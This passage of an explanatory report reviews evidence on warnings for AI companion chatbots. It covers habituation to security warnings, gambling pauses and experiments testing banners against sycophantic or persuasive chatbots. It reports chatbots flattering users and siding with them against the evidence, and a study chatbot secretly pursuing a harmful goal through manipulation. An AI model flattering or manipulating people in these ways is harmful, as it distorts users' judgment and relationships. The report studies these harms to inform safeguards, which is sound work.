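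The researchers measured reactions to messages, and a teenager can call a warning discouraging without closing the app. Each person also rated many messages, so some may have judged a warning by how serious it sounded beside the others. A real user would see it alone, in the middle of doing something else. The experiment is a good way to choose wording for a trial on a working platform, but it cannot replace that trial.

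Research on vaping has a similar gap. A meta-analysis found that e-cigarette warnings reduced interest in vaping and strengthened intentions to quit, according to UNC Lineberger's *E-cigarette warnings lower vaping interest and raise quit intentions*. The San Diego smokers also thought more about quitting, but this made no detectable difference to how much they smoked.

### What the more successful labels have in common

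The labels with the best results tended to be vivid, name a specific risk, or give people new information or a clear action to take. No label did all of this equally well, and the studies changed several features at once. The Whitehorse labels, for example, differed from the old one in size, colour and message. These features are worth trying in AI companion warnings, but the studies cannot show which one matters most.

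Vividness has the best support, provided that it provokes an emotional reaction. In the Purmehdi meta-analysis, frightening pictures had an average correlation of 0.23 with the outcomes, compared with 0.03, indistinguishable from zero, for pictures that were only eye-catching. There is no obvious picture of emotional dependence equivalent to the gangrenous foot on an Australian cigarette pack, but a company could show a short account from a former user who had stopped seeing friends. That would be more vivid than a line of grey text. However, frightening people who are already distressed has risks. Warnings about antidepressants, for example, may have kept some young people from treatment they needed.

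Specific wording is easier to achieve. According to Andrews, people understand specific statements better than general ones such as "consult your doctor", and disclosures of ten words or fewer better than longer ones. California's statement about suitability for minors is short but vague. "Some users find it hard to stop using this chatbot" is ten words long and identifies the problem. Given the First Amendment rulings, though, the wording easiest to defend in court may be the least useful.

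The Whitehorse researchers chose to warn about cancer partly because few Canadians knew that alcohol could cause it. An identity notice tells most users of an AI companion something they already know. Sycophancy may be less familiar, so a notice such as "This chatbot may agree with you even when you are wrong" could correct a misunderstanding. But a warning can work without new information, as pictures on cigarette packs led to more quit attempts without changing what smokers believed about their risk.

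One reason for warnings to suggest a clear action is that safe-use labels have had stronger effects on behaviour. Another is that fear fades quickly. Brewer and colleagues think their pictures might have worked better with a quitline number, which they left out because tobacco companies had challenged it in court. Purmehdi proposes rewriting some warnings about cutting down as advice on safer use. A label on a sugary drink, for instance, could state how many minutes of running would burn off the calories.

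A safe-use warning on a companion chatbot could tell users to talk to someone they trust before acting on the chatbot's advice about medication, money or a relationship. Users might be more likely to comply because they could do so without giving up the chatbot, but the warning would do little for someone whose main problem is how much time they spend chatting.

Support from outside the label may matter as much as its design. In the Purmehdi analysis, warnings that also appeared in advertising or other promotion had an average correlation of 0.49, and warnings seen with other people present averaged 0.33. These averages are rough because they rest on only six and five results respectively, but smokers in the picture group did talk about their warnings, and everyone in Whitehorse could read about the labels in the news. People usually talk to an AI companion alone, so nobody else sees the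 notice or asks about it. A school lesson or public campaign on the same risk could prompt some of that discussion.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Unlike a cigarette pack, an AI companion can weaken a warning after the user has read it, by sending a reassuring message or claiming to be different from other chatbots. A company could also use the conversation to improve the warning, for example by showing advice about medication when the user mentions stopping a prescription, which no printed label can do.

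The evidence of harm is also weaker for chatbots than for cigarettes. Scientists had established that smoking causes fatal disease long before anyone put pictures on American packs, so a label that led people to smoke less was very likely to improve their health. For most chatbot users, the causal link between use and harm is uncertain, and a warning that drove away people like those in the Replika trial described earlier would reduce use without any clear social benefit.

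A fall in chat time would be weaker evidence that a warning had succeeded than a fall in cigarette sales. Quitting altogether is the natural measure of success for cigarette warnings, but someone who uses an AI companion to practise a difficult conversation may have no reason to stop, and a person with few other sources of support could be worse off without it.

Alcohol is a better comparison in this respect, because public health advice usually allows for moderate use. At the time of the Whitehorse study, Canada's guidelines set upper limits of 10 standard drinks a week for women and 15 for men, and the labels helped people count their drinks. The chatbot trials so far have not established a comparable limit or a unit for measuring it. An hour spent planning a holiday does not carry the same risk as an hour spent discussing a delusion, so a label that gave only a limit in hours could falsely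 reassure someone at risk.

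## Do people stop noticing repeated warnings?

Someone in New York who talks to an AI companion every day will see the opening notice 365 times a year, and will soon know the wording without reading it. People pay less attention to a signal that keeps returning without consequence, an effect called habituation. According to Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, people form a mental model of a warning when they first see it. The brain automatically compares each later warning with that model and responds less if the two match. Changing the warning can revive the response, and some of it returns after a rest. People are usually unaware of this process, so asking users is a poor way to find out whether they still notice a warning.

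A user can also read a warning and deliberately dismiss it because they think it is wrong or meant for someone else. Fatigue, by contrast, comes from the total number of warnings a person faces. Someone who has closed twenty pop-ups in a morning may pay little attention to the next one, even if they have never seen it before.

Users may click "OK" on a warning because of habituation, dismissal or fatigue, and each needs a different remedy. Changing the warning's colour may counter habituation, but it won't persuade a user who has read the warning and disagrees with it. The remedy for fatigue is fewer warnings.

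### Computer-security warnings

Vance and colleagues measured habituation by showing security warnings to 15 people in a brain scanner on five consecutive days. Half of the warnings always looked the same, and the rest varied, with an added symbol, a red background, or an animation that made the warning jiggle or grow. The researchers also tracked eye movements and counted how many times people's gaze settled on a point.

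The eye-movement count fell from an average of 9.1 on the first day to 7.4 on the fifth, with more than half of the drop occurring by the second day. Activity in visual areas of the brain also declined with repetition. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to offset the overall loss. When the warnings varied, the eye-movement count fell about a third more slowly within a day and about a fifth more slowly across days.

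People in the scanner saw 260 images a day, far more warnings than anyone sees in ordinary life, and did not have to make any decisions about them. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment on students' own phones. For three weeks, 102 students downloaded and rated apps from a store the researchers had secretly built. Before each download, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students to reject any app that requested one of four dangerous permissions, such as permission to delete their photos or charge their credit card.

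At the start, students in both groups rejected 87 percent of the dangerous apps. After three weeks, those who always saw the same warning design rejected 55 percent, while those who saw varied designs rejected 76 percent. Variation prevented about two-thirds of the decline. The students had seen an average of only 71 warnings each, about five per weekday.

These students had good reasons to keep reading, because the list of permissions changed from app to app and they had been told they could lose course credit for approving too many dangerous apps. An identity notice has the same content every time and no penalty for ignoring it, so attention to it could fade faster. However, some of the students' decline may have been deliberate. A student who installed a dangerous app and came to no harm might have decided that the rule didn't matter. The field experiment cannot separate that decision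 from habituation, and three weeks is too short to show whether people eventually stop noticing varied warnings too.

People who get used to one message can also miss the next one. Vance and colleagues cite an online experiment in which people repeatedly saw the same dialog box before its text changed. Only 14 percent noticed the change immediately. If a company showed an identity notice every day and then put a warning about dependence in the same grey box, users could miss the new warning too.

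Warnings in web browsers have a better record. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed what Chrome and Firefox users did after 25.4 million security warnings. The table shows how often they clicked through to the site anyway.

| Reason for the warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---:|---:|
| Site may install malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Site may be a scam to steal personal details (phishing) | 9.1% | 18.0% |
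| Browser cannot verify the site's identity | 33.0% | 70.2% |

The warnings about malicious software and phishing had several advantages over a line of text in a chat window. They filled the page, named a danger and appeared just as the user was about to run into it. They were nearly always correct, and they were uncommon. Chrome browsers that showed any malware warnings showed an average of about three in a month. Users could also obey by going back a page, which is much easier than leaving a companion chatbot mid-conversation.

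Browser warnings about a website's identity often result from a harmless mistake by the site's owner. People who see many false alarms have some reason to click through the next one. Chrome users bypassed the most common type of identity error 82 percent of the time, and about half of those who did so took less than 1.7 seconds. They clicked through warnings about expired certificates, a less common error, 57 percent of the time and took longer to decide. Akhawe and Felt consider this pattern consistent with fatigue, although they did not track how individual users' responses changed over time.

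Requiring more clicks did little to deter people. Chrome users had to click twice to bypass a warning about malicious software and Firefox users only once, yet Chrome users bypassed it more often. Few people sought extra information either. Users clicked "Help me understand" on only 1.6 percent of Chrome's identity warnings. A chatbot notice that explains the risk only behind a "Learn more" link will therefore inform very few people.

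### Pop-ups and forced pauses in gambling

Gambling pop-ups are a closer comparison for break prompts because they also interrupt an activity the user wants to continue. Bjørseth, Simensen and colleagues (2021), in *The Effects of Responsible Gambling Pop-Up Messages on Gambling Behaviors and Cognitions*, combined 18 studies and found an average short-term effect on behaviour of about half a standard deviation. That would be a substantial benefit, but results varied widely between studies. A later review, *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* (2024), describes the evidence on generic pop-ups as mixed and cites one study in which negative messages were associated with more gambling.

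An effect size can also make a rare response look more impressive than it is. Auer and Griffiths (2015), in *Testing normative and self-appraisal feedback in an online slot-machine pop-up*, studied a pop-up that appeared after 1,000 consecutive games, or about an hour of play. The original version gave the number of games and asked whether the player wanted to continue. A new version added that few people play that long, that the chance of winning doesn't improve with time, and that a break often helps.

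The original message led 0.67 percent of players to stop immediately, and the new one about 1.4 percent. Auer and Griffiths convert the difference to an effect size of 0.42, not far below the average in the meta-analysis, but the new message stopped only seven or eight more sessions per 1,000 in which it appeared. Of the players who stopped after the new message, 71 percent ignored it on at least one other occasion. The researchers counted only immediate stops, so they would have missed anyone who took the advice later.

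Forced pauses have larger immediate effects because a player does not have to agree to them. In August 2021 an online casino company began blocking British customers from playing or depositing for an hour after their tenth deposit of the day. *The Effect of a Mandatory Play Break on Subsequent Gambling Behavior* (Auer and Griffiths, 2022) compared the four weeks before and after the change. Among customers who made a tenth deposit, the share who made no further deposit that day rose from 27 to 68 percent, and the share who placed no further bet rose from 0.1 to 45 percent.

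Part of that change was automatic, since a customer blocked at 11:30 p.m. could not bet again before midnight. The benefit also seems to have been brief. The next day, 59 percent of customers made a deposit, compared with 58 percent before the company introduced the block, and slightly more placed a bet. The researchers had data from only one company, so they could not tell whether blocked customers went to another casino.

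A randomized experiment in Norway supports the idea that the length of a pause matters. In *Cooling Off and the Effects of Mandatory Breaks in Online Gambling*, Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues (2023) studied gamblers who received a pause of 90 seconds, five minutes or 15 minutes after an hour of continuous play. Longer pauses led people to stay away longer once they were free to return. In an earlier analysis of the same experiment, the median time to return was within two minutes after the shorter pauses and more than six minutes after a 15-minute pause. The length of the pause didn't affect how much people bet when they came back, and most of the effect on time away disappeared when the experiment ended.

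### Time prompts on TikTok and ChatGPT

In March 2023 TikTok introduced a 60-minute daily limit for minors, which they could easily bypass. A lawsuit by the state of Kentucky revealed that, in an internal test, the time prompts reduced teenagers' average use by 1.4 percent, from 108.5 to 107 minutes a day, according to ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform* (2024).

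The published accounts don't give the size of the test or its margin of error. The average could also hide a useful effect on a few people. If one teenager in twenty cut down by half an hour and the rest ignored the prompt, the average would fall by the same minute and a half.

Kentucky alleges that TikTok never intended the prompt to have much effect. According to the state's complaint, the company planned to reconsider the design if teenagers' use fell by more than 10 percent, and one of its measures of success was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage". Louisville Public Media (2024) reports that, according to the complaint, use fell by far less than TikTok had expected and approved. TikTok responded that Kentucky had taken misleading quotes and outdated documents out of context.

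If the allegations are true, the result shows how little a time prompt can do when the company that made it wants to protect engagement. A company trying to reduce use might have chosen a prompt that was harder to bypass, or kept changing it until it worked. The small effect is therefore weak evidence against time prompts in general, but stronger evidence that having a prompt doesn't prove a company has protected its users.

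OpenAI added break prompts to ChatGPT in August 2025. During a long session, users see a pop-up saying that they have been chatting for a while, with the question "is this a good time for a break?" Windows Report's *ChatGPT Will Now Ask You to Take Breaks in Long Conversations* says users have to dismiss it to continue. In its announcement, OpenAI said the prompts would appear during long sessions, without defining "long", and promised to keep adjusting the timing, according to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI updating ChatGPT to encourage healthier use*.

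The idea came from OpenAI's research with the MIT Media Lab in early 2025. *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that safety researchers were unsure how hard to push for it, partly because some colleagues thought the study was too small and poorly designed. The company adopted it months later, after reports of severe effects on some users.

When OpenAI launched the prompt, it gave no figures on its effect, and neither the company nor outside researchers appear to have published any since. OpenAI could measure the effect by withholding the prompt from a random group of users, but the result would depend on which outcome it measured. The company says it judges success by whether people return rather than by how long they stay. By that measure, a prompt that ended a four-hour session at midnight could look no better than one that everyone ignored, if the users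 all came back the next day.

### What a three-hour interval means

How often users would see New York's three-hour reminder depends on how long their sessions last. Public data on the length of AI companion sessions are lacking, so any estimate must rely on other data. In the slot-machine study, only 1.4 percent of sessions reached 1,000 games, or about an hour. If companion sessions were similar, at most 1.4 percent would last three hours, and probably far fewer.

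A simple model gives a rough idea of how much lower. It assumes that people chat once a day, and that their chance of stopping in the next minute doesn't depend on how long they have been chatting. An average session of 14 minutes would then match the gambling figure. The second row of the table uses 28 minutes, about the daily average of the heaviest user in the trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The third row represents a much heavier user.

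| Average session | Sessions that reach 30 minutes | Sessions that reach three hours | Chance of seeing a three-hour reminder within a year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 14 minutes | 12% | 0.0003% | 0.1% |
| 28 minutes | 34% | 0.16% | 45% |
| 60 minutes | 61% | 5% | Nearly 100% |

In this model, anyone whose sessions average 17 minutes or less has a less than 1 percent chance of seeing even one three-hour reminder in a year. The model probably understates the number of very long sessions, since a person absorbed in a conversation may become less likely to stop. But it also assumes that people do all of the day's chatting in one sitting, and splitting that time into shorter sittings would make the reminder even rarer.

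The heaviest users could see too many notices. Someone who chats for just over six hours a day without a break would see one at the start, another after three hours and a third after six, or 1,095 a year. They would pass 71, the average number of warnings in the app-store experiment, in 24 days.

A shorter interval would reach more people but increase the repetition. New Zealand requires gambling machines to interrupt play at irregular intervals of no more than 30 minutes, as Bjørseth and colleagues note. A half-hour rule for chatbots would reach about a third of the sessions in the second row of the table. The six-hour user would see 13 notices a day, including the one at the start, or 4,745 a year.

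### Fixed, varied, triggered and blocking notices

A fixed notice is adequate for a fact that people need to learn only once. If a chatbot shows the same identity notice every day for a year, the 364 notices after the first will add little. Varying the design makes more sense for advice that stays useful, such as checking medical information, than for a fact users already know, since a new colour adds no information. A company could also vary the content, with a notice about sycophancy one week and one about sleep the next.

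A triggered notice appears in response to something in the conversation, so users see it less often and it is more likely to be relevant. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested one with 488 people who sought advice from a chatbot that was secretly pursuing a harmful goal. When the chatbot used a manipulative tactic, the interface labelled the message and explained the tactic. People who saw these notices shifted their beliefs toward the chatbot's goal 78 percent less than people who did not.

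Timing and position also seem to matter. In a pilot with 12 volunteers, people paid attention to labels directly below the manipulative messages but rarely used a panel that stayed open beside the chat. They were less interested in the explanations when the manipulation was already obvious. Each person had only one conversation, so the pilot did not test whether the labels would still work after a month. If the system often mistook ordinary affection for manipulation during that time, users could learn to ignore it, as Chrome users may have learned to ignore warnings after false alarms.

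Blocking is the only one of these approaches that can limit use even if nobody reads the message. It suits harms caused by long sessions, such as lost sleep. The gambling research suggests that a pause should last at least 15 minutes, and that its benefits may not carry over to the next day. A blocked user can also open a different chatbot, and someone in distress may lose their only source of comfort. Even a reminder that doesn't block anything can upset some users. A company that uses pauses would therefore need to keep crisis help available during them.

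## Do warnings change what chatbot users think and do?

Most experiments on warnings for chatbot users concern sycophancy or political persuasion, because both can affect people within a single conversation, while dependence takes weeks to develop. Sycophancy is still a useful test case because Moore and colleagues found that it was pervasive in the chat logs of harmed users.

### How much influence a warning has to cancel

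Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 chatbot models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49 percent more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Other members had voted that every one of these posters was in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51 percent of the time.

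The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the one closest to ordinary use, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. On seven-point scales afterwards, those with the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 1.03 points higher on having been in the right and 0.49 points lower on willingness to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing or changing their own behaviour. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again.

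Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute. Of those who received disapproving advice, 75 percent apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who received sycophantic advice. The letters are this research's closest measure of actual behaviour, although writing a letter for a researcher is easier than sending it.

These comparisons may overstate the effect of flattery because they had no neutral chatbot. The disapproving chatbot may have caused part of the difference by making people more apologetic. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) avoids this problem. Its five studies, one lasting three weeks, compare a sycophantic chatbot with one that presents several perspectives and takes no side. It reports that the harm extended to users' relationships with other people.

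In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people, using four political topics and four language models. Sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and made them more overconfident. The chatbots also left people more convinced that they were better than average, according to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*.

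Cheng and colleagues also tested whether it helps to know that advice comes from an AI. They showed 801 people replies to an imagined dilemma and told some that a person had written them and others that an AI had. The replies were the same in both cases. People who thought the adviser was an AI trusted it less, rated its advice lower and were less inclined to return to it. But the sycophantic replies influenced their judgment of the dispute as much as they influenced the judgment of people who thought the adviser was human.

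### Three banners against none

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of a warning. The final sample was 2,610 online participants who had been in a common kind of dispute, such as one about excluding someone or interfering in somebody else's business. They each discussed their dispute for eight turns with the same chatbot, a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable.

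The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. One group saw no banner. For the other three, a banner stayed above the chat throughout the conversation:

- The identity banner read "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- The sycophancy banner identified the chatbot as AI and added: "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong."
- The harm banner repeated the sycophancy warning and said that this behaviour had "negative impacts on people's social relationships and well-being".

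The identity banner made no detectable difference to anything the researchers measured. Its effects on people's opinions of the chatbot were all smaller than 0.08 standard deviations. All twelve state laws on companion chatbots rely on some version of this notice. The result suggests that the notice offers little protection against flattery. It may still help people who believe they are talking to a person, because the participants presumably already knew they were talking to an AI.

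The two stronger banners did change people's opinions of the chatbot. People who saw either banner trusted the chatbot less, considered it less objective and were less likely to say they would return, so some of them must have read the banner and believed it. However, both groups felt just as understood and cared for as people who saw no banner.

This trial closely followed the live-chat experiment by Cheng and colleagues, so the earlier results roughly indicate how much influence a banner would have to cancel. The second column of the table converts those results into standard deviations, using their confidence intervals to estimate how much people's answers varied. The other columns show the effects of the two stronger banners.

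| Outcome | Sycophantic rather than disapproving chatbot | Sycophancy banner | Harm banner |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Trust in the chatbot's integrity | +0.27 | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its competence | +0.31 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Intention to return | +0.31 | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | +0.63 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −0.26 | +0.06 | −0.01 |

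The banners offset more than half of the extra trust in the chatbot's integrity and between a third and a half of the extra intention to return. They offset only about a seventh of the increase in people's belief that they were right, a reduction that was not statistically significant. If some of the effect in the second column came from disapproval rather than flattery, the banners offset a somewhat larger share of the flattery's effect than these fractions.

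The changes in opinion were also slight. None of the banners' effects reached 0.2, the conventional threshold for a small effect. The researchers tested many outcomes, and some results, such as the sycophancy banner's effect on trust in the chatbot's competence, only just reached statistical significance. The evidence for a fall in trust in the chatbot's integrity is stronger.

### How strong is the null result?

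A warning may have an effect even if a trial's result is not statistically significant. Before running their trial, Ibrahim and colleagues chose 0.15 standard deviations as the smallest improvement that would matter. They would conclude that a banner had no meaningful effect on people's judgment only if the confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) excluded an improvement that large. The table gives the most favourable end of each interval.

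| Banner | Largest plausible fall in belief that one was right | Largest plausible rise in willingness to repair |
|---|---:|---:|
| Identity | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Sycophancy | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Harm | 0.20 | 0.09 |

Of the six results, only the effects of the identity and harm banners on willingness to repair clearly pass the test. The identity banner's effect on people's belief that they were right is at the threshold after rounding, and the other three results fail. The paper's title therefore overstates its data by saying that warnings do not shift the chatbot's influence. The abstract is more accurate in saying that the stronger warnings do "not reliably reduce" that influence.

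The warnings may still have a small benefit, but a large one is unlikely. Even a reduction of 0.20 in people's belief that they were right would offset less than a third of the effect that Cheng and colleagues found. The harm banner's estimated effect was 0.09. A trial would need about 1,900 people per group to reliably detect an effect of that size, roughly three times as many as this one had.

The evidence is less decisive on willingness to repair, because sycophancy had a smaller effect on it. The favourable limit for the sycophancy banner, an improvement of 0.17, would offset about two-thirds of that effect. But the harm banner, which contained the same warning plus a sentence about harm, had an effect close to zero. Unless the added sentence undid the benefit, the sycophancy banner's true effect is probably small as well.

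Ibrahim and colleagues cite a study of political conversations, *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models* (Marvel and Ju, 2026), as evidence that warning labels did not reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic chatbots produce. This similar finding makes it less likely that the earlier result is limited to personal quarrels, where people may be especially reluctant to admit fault.

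### Less desire to return

For AI companions, the most valuable effect of the stronger banners may be that they reduce users' intention to return. The sycophancy banner lowered it by about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. A user who comes back less often receives less flattery, even if each conversation is as persuasive as before. Risk warnings are also meant to encourage people who are becoming dependent to use the chatbot less.

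Ibrahim and colleagues asked how likely people were to use the chatbot again for similar questions but did not track whether they did. As with the San Diego smokers, people's stated intentions may not change their behaviour. A user put off by a banner could also switch to a different chatbot.

If the banner did reduce visits, a company that makes money from frequent use would have a reason not to show it. The identity banner would be more attractive to that company, since it had no detectable effect on people's intention to return and can satisfy many of the new laws.

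### Warnings about persuasion

The best evidence that a warning can reduce a chatbot's influence comes from *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026). In two experiments, 3,208 Americans stated their views on a political issue, talked to a chatbot instructed to change them, and then stated their views again. The first experiment was about housing policy and the second covered 15 topics. The chatbot always argued against the user's original position, except with people near the middle of the scale.

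Before the conversation, some participants read a short warning that chatbots can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate and may present information selectively. The warning reduced the change in people's views by 48 percent (confidence interval 37 to 59 percent). In the second experiment, some people also learned which side the chatbot would take, but this made no detectable difference.

The benefit was modest in absolute terms. Without a warning, people's views moved an average of 8.4 points toward the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale, though that average is very uncertain. The warning reduced the movement by about two points. This is a quarter of 8.4 rather than half because the researchers calculated the percentage and the averages separately, and the studies carried different weight in each. The evidence that the warning reduced the movement is therefore stronger than the evidence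 that it halved it.

Two other experiments found similar protection. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found, in a test with 1,500 people, that disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade reduced persuasion on policy questions. Smith and colleagues' labels on manipulative messages, described earlier, also reduced a chatbot's influence. Together, these experiments show that chatbot warnings sometimes work.

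The results may differ from those of the banner trial because the chatbots behaved differently. Orchinik and Rand's chatbot argued with people, so a warning gave them a reason to keep the opinion they already had. A sycophantic chatbot tells people that they are right, so they have to doubt themselves to resist it. The warnings also differed in content, since Orchinik and Rand's described a possible motive and the other described a habit of agreeing. No experiment has yet compared the same warning on a chatbot that argues and one that flatters.

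The two sets of results may also be closer than they first appear. In Orchinik and Rand's first experiment, the warning had an effect of roughly 0.15 standard deviations after adjusting for people's starting views. The results for both of the stronger banners are compatible with an effect of that size on people's belief that they were right. An effect that size would be a large share of a small political shift, but only about a quarter of sycophancy's effect on how right people felt.

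Changes in trust did not match changes in influence in either study. Ibrahim and colleagues found that warned users trusted the chatbot less but were influenced about as much. Orchinik and Rand found that warned users were influenced less, while their general trust in AI did not fall significantly. A company that tested a warning only by asking users how much they trusted its chatbot could therefore adopt an ineffective warning or reject an effective one.

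### Lessons in how to use a chatbot

A longer explanation could teach people what to do about a chatbot's weaknesses, which a one-line banner can't. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) tested such an explanation on 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. Some read a basic introduction to ChatGPT. The others spent an average of about four minutes on a longer text that also covered how it works, its limitations and how to use it wisely. All the students then attempted eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's suggested answers, half of which were wrong.

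| Response to ChatGPT's suggestions | Basic introduction | Longer lesson |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accepted a wrong suggestion | 56% | 49% |
| Rejected a correct suggestion | 19% | 37% |

The fall in accepted mistakes was not statistically significant (d = −0.25), but the rise in rejected correct answers was (d = 0.78). The lesson seems to have made students more suspicious of ChatGPT without making them much better at spotting its errors. With only 36 students, though, the study could have missed a large reduction in accepted mistakes, or a moderate increase. Puppart and Aru also cite earlier experiments with other AI systems in which short texts or reminders to check the advice reduced over-reliance.

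In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) taught people to change how they asked questions. Sixty adults with little experience of chatbots ranked items by their usefulness in imagined survival situations, discussed their choices with GPT-4o and then made a final ranking. Halfway through, everyone watched a video that mentioned sycophancy. One group then received general advice on writing prompts, and the other advice on countering sycophancy, such as leaving their own assumptions out of the question and asking for criticism.

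The specific advice made GPT-4o much less likely to repeat a user's mistakes in the same positions in the ranking. But the overall share of mistakes that GPT-4o repeated did not fall significantly, and the final rankings of people given the advice were no more accurate than the other group's. Both groups had heard about sycophancy, so the experiment could not show whether the basic warning helped.

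More extensive teaching may be more effective. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a two-hour workshop for 116 pupils aged 13 to 15 improved how they checked a chatbot's answers during a science task, at least in the short term. A school could provide a workshop this long, but a company is unlikely to require one before someone opens an app.

These lessons were mostly about errors of fact or reasoning, where a user can find the right answer by checking. TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that a June 2026 research review found warnings about chatbot mistakes had weak and mixed effects. The review distinguished between doubting an answer, checking it, checking it successfully and acting differently as a result, since a user could doubt an answer without doing any of the rest. But someone who asks whether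 they were right to stop speaking to a sister can't look up the answer, although they could ask another person.

### Do users already allow for flattery?

Research on sycophancy may make AI advice look worse than it is, and so overstate the need for a warning. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, studied 1,500 people making decisions such as how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger and which public policies to support. Each person faced ten of 30 possible tasks and first said which way they were leaning. They then decided without a chatbot, after talking to an ordinary one, or after talking to one that the researchers had made more sycophantic.

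The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63 percent more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Even so, it brought the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together. On questions with a correct answer, it improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82 percent had expected the chatbot to drive people further apart.

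Extra sycophancy weakened this moderating effect but did not leave people significantly further apart than if they had used no chatbot. People also rated the more sycophantic version as less useful and less enjoyable. Conlon and Schwardmann think users expect some flattery and allow for it, while still learning from the chatbot's facts and counterarguments.

This does not contradict the findings of Cheng and colleagues, who compared a sycophantic chatbot with a critical one rather than with no chatbot. Flattering advice can be worse than frank advice but still better than none. The tasks also differed greatly, because a person choosing investments can learn something from a biased adviser, but a chatbot given only one side of a quarrel has few facts to offer about the other. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, even in their political experiments, Rathje and colleagues found no effect from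 standard models, only from versions explicitly instructed to be sycophantic or the opposite.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) reports two user studies of chatbots with different levels of sycophancy. People changed their opinions about equally often with each version, but in different directions. They were less satisfied with the version designed to be objective, and trusted it less than the standard one. Users may therefore resist a less sycophantic chatbot even if it gives them better advice.

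If people already allow for ordinary flattery, a general warning will add little. It should help most when a chatbot flatters them more than they expect, but Conlon and Schwardmann did not test a warning. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, the chatbot sided with users throughout. The banner told users to expect agreement, but had little effect on how right they felt. People may find it easier to discount flattery about an investment than about themselves.

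### Months of use, attached users and children

None of these experiments tested a warning on people who already had a relationship with a chatbot. Participants first used the chatbot in the study, talked to it briefly and had no reason to be attached to it. Someone who has confided in the same Replika character for a year might dismiss a banner that a new user would believe. They might also have noticed the flattery long ago and decided that they enjoy it.

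The effects could also change over time. Ibrahim and colleagues measured people's reactions immediately after one conversation, when the banner was new. After several months, users could become so used to the banner that it no longer affected even their trust. The warning could also become more convincing as users repeatedly saw the chatbot agree with them.

There is little evidence on how warnings affect children, even though lawmakers have written many of the strictest rules for them. The science workshop included younger teenagers, but it taught them to check schoolwork rather than to resist a companion chatbot's displays of affection. A 13-year-old may not understand the word "validate" in the sycophancy banner, and may have less experience of friends who flatter.

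The largest gaps in the evidence are about real behaviour and health. The banner trial measured how people judged their own conduct and what they intended to do, but not whether they called the other person or repaired the relationship. None of the experiments measured whether a warning reduced dependence, delusions or self-harm. Those harms are less common than ordinary quarrels, so a trial measuring them would need many more people, or would have to recruit people at higher risk and give them clinical support.

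## Why would a user who understands the warning still be swayed?

People who saw a banner about sycophancy understood it well enough to trust the chatbot less, but they still felt almost as sure that they had been in the right. Flattery may affect feelings that a warning does not. Even someone who reasons perfectly may also understand a warning and still be swayed.

### A perfectly rational user

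Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated a user who makes no errors of reasoning. She wants to know whether a claim is true, such as whether vaccines are safe. She revises her beliefs by Bayes' rule, a formula for how much a new piece of evidence should change a person's confidence. Each round of conversation has four steps:

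1. The user states an opinion. If she is 70 percent confident that vaccines are safe, there is a 70 percent chance that she says so and a 30 percent chance that she says the opposite.
2. The chatbot draws two relevant facts at random, such as two headlines from the day's news.
3. The chatbot chooses a reply. An impartial reply reports one of the two facts at random. A sycophantic reply reports whatever best supports the opinion the user has just stated, even if the chatbot has to make it up.
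4. The user updates her belief, and the next round begins.

The sycophancy rate is the chance that a given reply is sycophantic. The chatbot has no view of its own and supports whichever opinion the user stated last. A user's false belief can still grow stronger, because becoming slightly more confident in it makes the user more likely to state it again and get more support.

The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds at each sycophancy rate from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. The user always began undecided, and they counted how often she reached false certainty, meaning she was at least 99 percent certain of the wrong answer. A "naive" user, who treats every reply as impartial, almost never reached it at a rate of 0 but did so half the time at a rate of 1, because every reply then supported whatever she happened to say first.

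An "informed" user knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and how it chooses its replies, but not how often it is sycophantic. She has to infer that from the conversation while also working out whether the claim under discussion is true. She is like someone who has read a warning about sycophancy and understood it better than any real person could.

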